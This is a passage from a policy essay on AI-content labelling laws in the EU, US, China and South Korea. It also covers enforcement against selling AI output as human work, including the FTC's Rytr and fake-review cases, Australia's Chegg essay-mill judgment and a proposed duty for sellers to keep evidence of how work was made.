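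South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users about it and label the output. People who only use those services to make something have no such duty.

| Law | Who must act | Does it cover text? | In force since | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI companies and professional users | Yes, but few texts need a visible label | August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower) |
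| California AI Transparency Act | AI companies, later also platforms and camera makers | No | August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| New York synthetic performer law | Advertisers | No | June 2026 | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users who post | Yes | September 2025 | Set by other existing laws |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses | Yes | January 2026 | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), with no fines for at least the first year |

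The California figure comes from the state legislature's analysis of the amendment. If a missing tool counts as one violation, a company that lacked the tool for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for a leading AI developer.

### What a missing label means

None of these laws defines "human-made" or lets a buyer conclude from a missing label that a person did the work. In the EU, a new book with no label could be a book that a person wrote, an AI-generated novel, an AI-generated history that an editor checked, or an AI-generated guide to climate policy whose publisher broke the law. A missing label is most informative in China, because a platform has at least checked the post, but the platform's software can miss AI text.

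The EU also offers publishers a free set of icons for labelling AI content. PPC Land lists three, including a basic one and one that reads "Fully AI-Generated". There is no official icon for work written entirely by a person.

The EU's stated aims include reducing impersonation, misinformation and fraud, and the exceptions to its disclosure rules make sense if the worry is that people will believe something false about the world. An editor who checks an AI-written article for invented quotations has dealt with much of that worry, but this doesn't help a reader who wanted an article by a human reporter.

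### An AI novel, a humanised essay and a human chatbot

A self-publisher in Germany who generates a fantasy novel and sells it under an invented name, with an AI-generated portrait of the author, may have to label the portrait but not the novel. The European Commission's guidelines give AI-generated fantasy novels as an example of text that needs no label. The portrait, however, probably counts as a deep fake, because it shows a plausible person and readers would take it for a photograph of the author. The same reasoning would apply to Eileen and Patrick, the invented jewellers of C'est La Vie.

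Neither California nor New York would require a label on the novel itself. South Korea's duties would apply only to the company that provided the writing software. China's measures would require anyone who posted the novel online to declare that it was AI-generated.

The EU's labelling rule doesn't cover an essay that a student buys, because nobody publishes it. The rule on hidden marks applies to the AI company whose model wrote the draft, but humanising can weaken or remove the mark. Humanising software is usually an AI system that generates text, so its maker must mark the output too. A tool that complied would be nearly useless to its customers. Its maker could try to rely on the exception for systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The guidelines leave some room for that argument, because their example of rewriting that needs a mark is text whose "style, structure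 and meaning" have all changed. A person who rewrites the essay by hand has no duty under either rule.

None of these laws covers a person posing as a chatbot. Article 50 requires companies to disclose that their chatbots are AI, but the guidelines apply this only to systems that meet the legal definition of AI, which excludes a worker in Manila who types replies under the name of a digital assistant. If AI drafts the replies, the company may not have to disclose that either, provided the worker reviews them properly before sending them and is the customer's main contact.

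California's new customer service law also wouldn't stop a company from presenting a human as a chatbot. From January 2027, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a chatbot as a human (Faisal, 2026, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*). They must also make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or schedule an appointment (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). Neither Nate nor Presto would have broken a disclosure law by hiding its workers, so general rules against misleading customers and investors have to cover that.

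### Signs of compliance so far

The EU and California rules are about four months old, so there isn't much of an enforcement record yet. The best evidence so far concerns California's checking tools. Gonzalez (2026), in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, drew attention to the missing tools on 18 August. That month, Indicator could find detectors from only six of thirteen AI companies. Some of the other seven may have been too small for the original Act to cover, so this isn't quite a compliance rate, but it is a poor start for a duty first enacted in 2024.

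The EU has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. By 18 November it had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 signed the section for AI providers and 219 the section for professional users, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno aren't on the list, though they can comply in other ways.

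Signing a code of practice does not show that a company follows it. Reinisch (2026) writes in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta has been working since February 2024 to help people identify AI content. Two years later, Instagram still missed most of the AI images in Indicator's audit. That audit took place before the law applied, so it measured voluntary labelling. A repeat in 2027 would be much more informative about compliance with the law.

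Even perfect compliance in Europe might not improve Instagram's score much. The AI company has to mark the picture and the person who posts a deep fake has to label it, but the guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve the marks and let people see them. California's law may do more because it imposes duties on the platforms themselves.

China's internet regulator announced in February 2026 that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 posts in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures show that China is enforcing its rules and that many people were ignoring them, but the compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many AI posts there were.

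### Platforms that ask, and platforms that show the answer

For books, Amazon's own rules matter more than any of these laws. Authors who publish through its Kindle service must tell Amazon about any text, images or translations that an AI tool created, even if they edited the result heavily afterwards. They don't have to declare AI they used for brainstorming or for editing text they wrote themselves. Amazon doesn't show these declarations to buyers.

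Amazon could find out how honest its authors are by running a detector on a sample of books and comparing the results with the declarations. Outsiders can't do this. They know only that none of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample included any notice to readers about AI, although Pangram flagged text in more than a third of them.

Steam, the largest shop for computer games, requires developers to describe their use of generative AI and shows the description on the game's page. Totally Human Media, which analyses the games market, counted about 7,800 games with such a notice in July 2025, including roughly a fifth of that year's releases. Nobody has checked the games that carry no notice, so other developers may have used AI without disclosing it.

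YouTube also shows labels to viewers, but it asks creators only about realistic scenes that AI generated or altered. It doesn't ask whether AI wrote the script, so a documentary in which a human presenter reads AI-written text needs no label.

### Why mathematicians admit it

Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that by late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. Even if every new paper used AI, then, about half of those that used it disclosed it, and if fewer used it, the share was higher. Of the American newspaper articles that Pangram flagged, 7 in 200 disclosed AI use.

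A lower penalty for admitting AI use probably explains a good part of this gap. Other mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, in some cases with software, so its correctness isn't what economists call a credence good. Readers lose very little by learning that a machine found the key step, whereas learning that a machine helped write a memoir may remove the reason for reading it. Hiding the help is also risky, because colleagues ask questions at seminars and an author who can't explain a paper's central idea will be embarrassed.

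But doing academic work doesn't by itself make people disclose AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu) found that only 76 of about 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 disclosed it, although most of the journals studied had a policy on AI use. Those papers are older, and in many of them AI had probably only polished the prose, which authors may not have thought worth mentioning. Mathematicians in late 2026 often have a much larger AI contribution to declare. Some may also welcome the attention that an AI-assisted result attracts, which gives them a reason to disclose it.

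Mathematicians still face a penalty for disclosing AI help too. Universities treat a young researcher's papers as evidence of ability when hiring, and AI help makes that evidence weaker. Nobody seems to have compared how often job seekers and professors with permanent posts disclose AI help when both use it equally. If the penalty drives disclosure, the job seekers should disclose less often. If both groups disclose equally often, the habits of the field matter more.

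Disclosure rules work best where people have little reason to break them, but most false claims of human work come from markets where sellers expect to lose sales if they disclose that they used AI.

### The case for compulsory labels, and three objections

The best argument for compulsory labels is that sellers could no longer legally hide AI use by saying nothing. At present, a novelist who doesn't mention AI has said nothing false. If every seller had to answer a question about AI and every shop had to print the answer, omitting it would break the law, and a court could examine a false answer. Universal labels would also mean that honest sellers were no longer the only ones to lose trust by disclosing AI use. Both benefits depend on the label covering the product, and outside China these laws leave out most of the books, essays and product descriptions in which false claims of human authorship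 are common.

Critics object that nobody can say how much AI use should trigger a label. Lawmakers have answered this reasonably well for pictures, but much less well for writing. California's Act lists the changes to pictures that don't count, such as cropping, resizing and adjusting the colours. The EU's guidelines exempt "standard editing" and give examples of what does and doesn't qualify. For writing, the guidelines treat a grammar correction as minor and a paraphrase as significant, but an author may accept 2,000 trivial suggestions in a novel and end up with prose that no longer sounds like their own. A law could borrow Amazon's question of whether AI created the text or only helped to edit it, which is cruder but easier to answer.

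The second objection is that the state shouldn't force people to say things. It is strong in the United States, where the constitution protects people from compelled speech as well as from censorship. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on AI in election material, partly because the required label would have filled the whole screen of a parody video. But since 1985 the Supreme Court has allowed governments to make advertisers state plain facts that prevent deception, if the burden isn't excessive. New York's law fits that description fairly well. A compulsory notice on the cover of every AI-assisted novel would be much harder to defend. The EU makes a similar distinction by letting the makers of evidently artistic works disclose deep fakes in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

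The most serious objection is that only honest sellers will apply the labels, which may make dishonest sellers' unlabelled work more believable. Supporters reply that AI companies add hidden marks automatically, so these don't depend on the seller. This reply is good for pictures that come straight from a major company's system but poor for text, where paraphrasing can remove the mark.

The EU's fines, which are meant to deal with the remaining liars, are small for small sellers. The lower of the two limits applies to them, so a self-publisher with a turnover of €50,000 can be fined at most €1,500. If the chance of a fine is one in ten, the expected cost is €150, less than many authors spend on a cover. The limit is a percentage of the previous year's turnover, so a seller who started trading this spring might owe nothing.

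## Enforcement against false claims of human work

Laws against misleading customers are much older than the disclosure laws, and they can apply to any seller who falsely says that a person made something. Yet no regulator or court in the United States, the European Union, Britain or Australia appears to have punished a business mainly for selling AI output as human work, though a few cases come close.

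The closest case is from Germany, where a court in Darmstadt refused to pay a specialist in oral and maxillofacial surgery any fee for an expert report because AI had produced large parts of it without disclosure, according to heise online's *Court cancels fee*. Courts hire experts for their own judgement, so this was in substance a false claim of human work, with the court as the buyer. A guide for expert witnesses from the IHK, Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, lists the November 2025 decision as not yet final. It warns that experts who hide heavy AI use could also face a fine.

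In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's own regulator, ruled against an online shop called Henry's Boots. Its advertisements showed a cobbler and claimed that he had made shoes by hand for over 30 years and was closing his workshop. The ASA understood that Henry did not exist and that the pictures of him were AI-generated. The jewellers of C'est La Vie were also AI-generated. Nobody established who made the boots.

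The closest American criminal case concerned fake listeners. Michael Smith used bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI songs billions of times, and pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Because the listeners were fake, the royalties would have been just as fraudulent if a human band had recorded the songs.

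In a private suit filed the same month, a journalist accuses Superhuman, which owns the writing assistant Grammarly, of selling AI-generated comments attributed to well-known writers and editors. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026) describes the complaint as being about the misuse of hundreds of people's names. Subscribers may have been wrong about who wrote the comments they paid for, but none of them brought the suit.

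By contrast, the FTC and the SEC have brought at least 17 cases over false claims about AI since the start of 2024. Only two of these, Nate and Presto, rested on hidden workers, so the total exaggerates the gap. If only lies about who did the work count, the United States has had two cases over false claims of AI work and none over false claims of human work. The German fee adds one case of false human work if it counts as a punishment.

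### The rule on fake reviews

The FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices covers false claims of human work as well as false claims about AI. But the FTC normally can't get a civil penalty for a first violation. The agency therefore wrote a specific rule for reviews, in force since 21 October 2024, which lets it go straight to federal court. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

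National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six banned practices. Businesses may not create, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist, who never used the product or whose experience was not as described. They also may not pay for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, hide an insider's connection to the company, run a supposedly independent review site about their own products, suppress bad reviews, or trade in fake followers and likes.

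MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* points out that the rule covers AI-generated reviews. But its test is whether a real customer had the experience described, not who worded the review. A similar rule for novels or illustrations would be much harder to write, because a false claim that a human wrote a novel concerns the writing itself.

For more than a year the FTC used the rule only to send ten warning letters. Its first case, in April 2026, was against TruHeight, which sold supplements that were supposed to make children taller. According to the FTC, employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews that the company presented as customers' own. TruHeight also allegedly used bots to run fake social media profiles, which posted software-generated comments as if from existing users. The bot allegation is the closest the FTC has come to punishing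 a business for passing off machine output as human, but the case was mainly about health claims and reviews written by people. The comments may not have needed generative AI.

The second case came in May against Premium Home Service, which allegedly invented thousands of local repair companies. The FTC says it also made up five-star reviews for them to dilute the one-star reviews from real customers. The fraud, as the announcement describes it, would be the same whether people or AI wrote the reviews.

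Buyers and competitors can also challenge false claims. According to the National Law Review, class actions in Florida, California and Illinois have challenged some of the same review practices under state law, and companies have faced complaints before the National Advertising Division, an American counterpart of the ASA. A publisher has an easier route because it can sue an author for breaking a contractual promise that a book is the author's own work, without showing that any reader was misled. No such suit over AI text seems to have reached judgment.

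### Rytr

The FTC has brought only one case centred on AI text that could pass as a customer's own words, and it was against Rytr, the company that sold the software. Rytr's AI writing assistant generated 43 kinds of text, including emails, story plots and, from April 2021, reviews. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, a user picked a tone, typed a few words and got up to three versions. The software added details that users had not supplied. It turned "this product" and "dog shampoo" into a review by a thrilled owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat, and a request about a roof inspection into one by "a roofer by trade" who had used the company for over two years.

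Some subscribers generated far more reviews than any customer could honestly write. Twenty-four produced over 10,000 each. One generated more than 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another more than 83,000 for packing and moving services. Unlimited output cost $29 a month. At that price, the handbag and watch reviews cost less than a tenth of a cent each.

In September 2024, the FTC charged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people and that the service was unfair. Under the FTC Act, a service is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Rytr settled on terms, set out in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), that banned it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews but required no payment.

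The commissioners voted 3-2 for the case, with Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissenting. Holyoak objected that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the reviews, which were drafts that users could edit. Holyoak also argued that the tool could improve honest reviews. For example, a dog owner who read the draft about reduced shedding might remember that their own dog had shed more and say so in the review.

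The FTC's majority gave its reasons in replies to members of the public. It told one that the tool was designed to produce thousands of detailed reviews from almost no input, and that these would be fake if posted because they reflected nobody's experience. Consumer Reports (2024) argued in its comment that fake reviews persist because those responsible, including platforms that tolerate them, face so few consequences.

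The majority made the order final on 16 December 2024, shortly before a change of administration. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. By December the commission had two members, Ferguson (now its chairman) and Mark Meador. They voted 2–0 to cancel the Rytr order, with the company's consent. The decision came out the same day as the ten warning letters about reviews, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025).

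FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains why both charges failed in the new majority's view. Courts had held suppliers responsible for customers' deception in three situations:

- The supplier wrote the deceptive marketing material.
- The product was inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to deceive.

The commissioners found that the complaint against Rytr didn't identify a false review that anyone had used or allege that Rytr knew what its customers did with the text. The complaint also acknowledged that the tool could produce an editable first draft. Ferguson had argued in dissent that makers of pencils and typewriters would also be liable under the complaint's theory. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint showed no likely injury and ignored the tool's benefits. The commissioners concluded that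 an order that corrected no violation could only hold back innovation.

Ferguson and Holyoak were right about the missing evidence. The FTC had the text of the reviews and the cities where the garage-door companies worked, so it could have searched review sites for matching sentences. One match would have answered their main objection. But the comparison to a pencil is weak, because Rytr's tool made up satisfied customers and the company kept records showing that one buyer produced 39,200 reviews of imitation luxury goods in a month. Those records might well have supported a charge that Rytr had reason to know, if the FTC had made one.

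Cancelling the order mainly helps toolmakers; people who post fake reviews face the same legal risk as before. The reasoning behind the cancellation would also protect many sellers of humanising software, since some customers only want less wooden prose. A company like Phrasly, which offered a refund if a detector caught its text, would find it harder to deny knowing that customers wanted to evade detection.

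### Laws against essay mills

Australia banned essay mills in 2020 and England followed in 2022. Both laws punish the sale of the work rather than a lie about who wrote it, so a mill that promises a human ghostwriter breaks the law whether it supplies one or supplies AI text. Neither ban gives a remedy to a student who was promised a human writer and received AI text.

The BBC found no case in England that had reached a first hearing by December 2025. Australia has had one successful case. Its higher-education regulator, TEQSA, sued Chegg, an American homework-help company, in October 2024 and did not win until March 2026. TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws* describes the case as the first of its kind in the country.

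Chegg's subscribers could post questions for experts to answer. In the Federal Court of Australia case *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc* (2026), Chegg admitted three contraventions involving students at Monash University. They concerned a database examination in November 2021, a programming assignment in January 2022 and an engineering assignment in May 2022. Human experts paid by Chegg's Indian subsidiary wrote all the answers, some by hand. One student copied an answer so closely that the submission contained the same errors.

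Chegg had told its experts not to answer exam questions and made students accept an "Honor Code" against cheating. The court still found against Chegg, although Justice Lenehan accepted that there was no evidence of deliberate wrongdoing or of senior managers' involvement. British essay sites' warnings to students not to hand in the work would presumably not have protected the sites in Australia either.

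The judgment could make it harder to use the Australian law against sellers of AI-written work. The law bans "the provision of work to or the undertaking of work for students", and the parties had suggested that "work" could mean either the labour or the finished product. Justice Lenehan defined it as the intellectual labour of the relevant person, to avoid a narrow reading that would let cheating services escape the ban by arguing about the product. But a seller who pastes a question into a chatbot does hardly any intellectual labour, while the resulting essay would plainly have counted as work if the word meant the finished product. Since people wrote all of Chegg's answers, the judge didn't have to decide whether the law covers AI essays. A later court could still decide that it does, based on the law's purpose.

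This matters for Gaumann and Veale's argument that some of these laws are broad enough to cover general AI services. Legislators left out requirements of intent or knowledge so that essay mills couldn't use disclaimers to avoid liability, and a chatbot that answers a pasted assignment does much the same thing as a mill. The Australian wording mostly supports them. It covers work that "could reasonably be regarded" as a substantial part of an assessment, TEQSA doesn't have to prove that the service went to a particular student, and the ban that Chegg broke doesn't mention payment. An AI company's main textual defence would be Justice Lenehan's definition of work.

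A case against a general chatbot still seems unlikely. Universities encourage some uses of these tools, and a regulator would have to explain why it sued one AI company over something every other chatbot also does. The more realistic danger is that laws this broad let a regulator choose whom to sue after the fact. A seller that advertises AI essays to schoolchildren is a much better target, and a law could single out such sellers by basing liability on what they promote.

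### Why there are so few cases

Part of the explanation is that cases take years. The judgment against Chegg came almost four and a half years after its first contravention, and prosecutors charged Nate's founder about five years after the statements to investors in early 2020. AI text only became good enough to sell widely as human in 2023. On the same timetable, the first cases about it would reach court in 2027 or 2028.

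False claims can also be hard to prove, depending on what the seller said. The ASA found the claims about Henry's boots misleading without having to establish who made them, because its code requires advertisers to hold evidence for factual claims and the shop produced none. The FTC can likewise win by showing that a seller had no reasonable basis for a claim. If an author says nothing about AI, regulators would first have to show that the name and portrait on the cover amount to a claim of human authorship, and then that AI wrote the text. The AI-washing cases were easier to prove because investigators could read Nate's and Presto's internal messages, which a self-publisher working alone would not have.

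Some sellers can't be found. The ASA's ruling names the trader behind Henry's Boots only as "Person(s) unknown", because the website gave no address and nobody answered the regulator's questions. The ASA told the trader not to run the advertisements again in that form and passed the matter to a compliance team. It didn't impose a fine, and it hadn't identified anyone to fine. Chegg, by contrast, was a listed company with a known head office and Australian revenue to protect.

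Each buyer loses little. STV News' *‘Robot puppy’ Facebook ad banned as customers report being misled* describes Tracy Ives, who saw an AI image of a stained-glass lamp, ordered it thinking it was handmade, and received a substandard one. The shop insisted that it was handmade and offered her 15 per cent off her next order. Hardly anyone would sue over a lamp. If 20,000 readers each pay $1 extra for a novel because they think a person wrote it, together they lose $20,000, well below the six-figure cost that the Authors Guild expects for a lawsuit. Ives knew that something was wrong, but most of those readers will never find out, and students who buy essays can't complain without admitting to cheating.

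The ASA told STV that its existing rules were enough to ban misleading AI advertisements. Its 2026 guidance, which the law firm Lewis Silkin summarises, applies those rules in full however an advertisement is made. The rules do cover these advertisements, but that doesn't help buyers when a seller ignores an ASA ruling.

### Penalties compared with profits

Chegg's A$500,000 penalty was 30 per cent of the A$1,665,000 maximum, and Chegg also had to pay A$150,000 in costs. At 65 to 70 US cents to the Australian dollar, the penalty was about 4 per cent of the company's Australian revenue in 2022 and 15 or 16 per cent in 2025, when that revenue was much lower. It was about 0.05 per cent of Chegg's worldwide revenue in 2022. Justice Lenehan thought the penalty was large enough to "sting".

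Whether the penalty would have deterred Chegg depends on how much cheating went unproved. The penalty equals about 17,500 monthly subscriptions at the top Australian price, or one month's subscription for about 15 per cent of the roughly 117,000 subscribers Chegg had there in 2022. If a smaller share than that had subscribed in order to cheat, each for a single month, the penalty was more than Chegg could have earned from them. Many would have stayed longer, so the true break-even share is lower. A competitor considering the same risk today would also have to consider that TEQSA has won only one such case in about five years.

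Smith agreed to forfeit a little over $8 million, roughly what he had made, so most of the deterrence has to come from the possible prison sentence of up to five years. TruHeight's order set a $4 million judgment, but the company and its owners could afford only $750,000, so the FTC suspended the rest once they had paid that. Rytr paid nothing, though its tools together brought in $3.8 million in a year.

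The maximum penalty under the fake-review rule, by contrast, can be unrealistically high. If each posted review counted as a violation, 83,000 of them would carry a maximum penalty of $4.4 billion, which no court would impose on a removals firm. For small sellers, the chance of getting caught matters much more than the maximum penalty.

### A duty to keep evidence

Lawmakers could raise that chance by requiring anyone who sells a product as human-made to keep records of how they made it and show them to a regulator on request. Advertisers in Britain and the United States already need evidence for their claims. This requirement would also specify which records are acceptable, such as drafts, sketches or dated photographs of work in progress, and how long sellers must keep them. The cancelled Rytr order required the company to keep certain records for five years, which would be a reasonable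 period for sellers too. Failing to produce any records would itself be a violation, so the regulator wouldn't have to prove that AI did the work.

This would make checking much less work, because the regulator would only have to send a letter asking for records and spend an hour or two reading them. In the earlier example of a seller with 200 disguised AI pictures, a 1 per cent chance of investigation meant that the penalty had to exceed 1.4 million. If the regulator could check one seller in five and every liar failed the check, a penalty of just over 70,000 would be enough.

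Some dishonest sellers could still produce convincing records, because AI can generate sketches and drafts as well as finished pictures. But sending forged records to a regulator is riskier than printing "handmade" on a label. The seller can no longer claim to have meant the word loosely, and the forgery is evidence of intent, which prosecutors usually struggle to find.

The scope of the duty is harder to settle. If it applied only to the words "human-made", dishonest sellers would switch to phrases like "crafted with care", and some honest ones would drop the claim to avoid the paperwork. The duty should also cover invented makers with portraits and life stories, since these persuade buyers at least as well as a label does. A pen name alone shouldn't trigger it. Exempting small businesses would spare potters with a market stall the paperwork, but a mass producer could then avoid the duty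 by splitting its sales among many small accounts.

The duty also wouldn't reach a trader who ignores letters, like the one behind Henry's Boots. Marketplaces could deal with such sellers if the law made them verify sellers' identities and hold back some of the money from work sold as human-made until the seller had produced records on request. The Darmstadt court could punish the surgeon easily because it hadn't paid yet. A marketplace that holds two months of a seller's income has the same advantage, even if the seller lives abroad under a false name. Honest sellers would have to wait for their money, and some would lose it because they had thrown away their drafts, so they would need a quick appeal to someone outside the marketplace.
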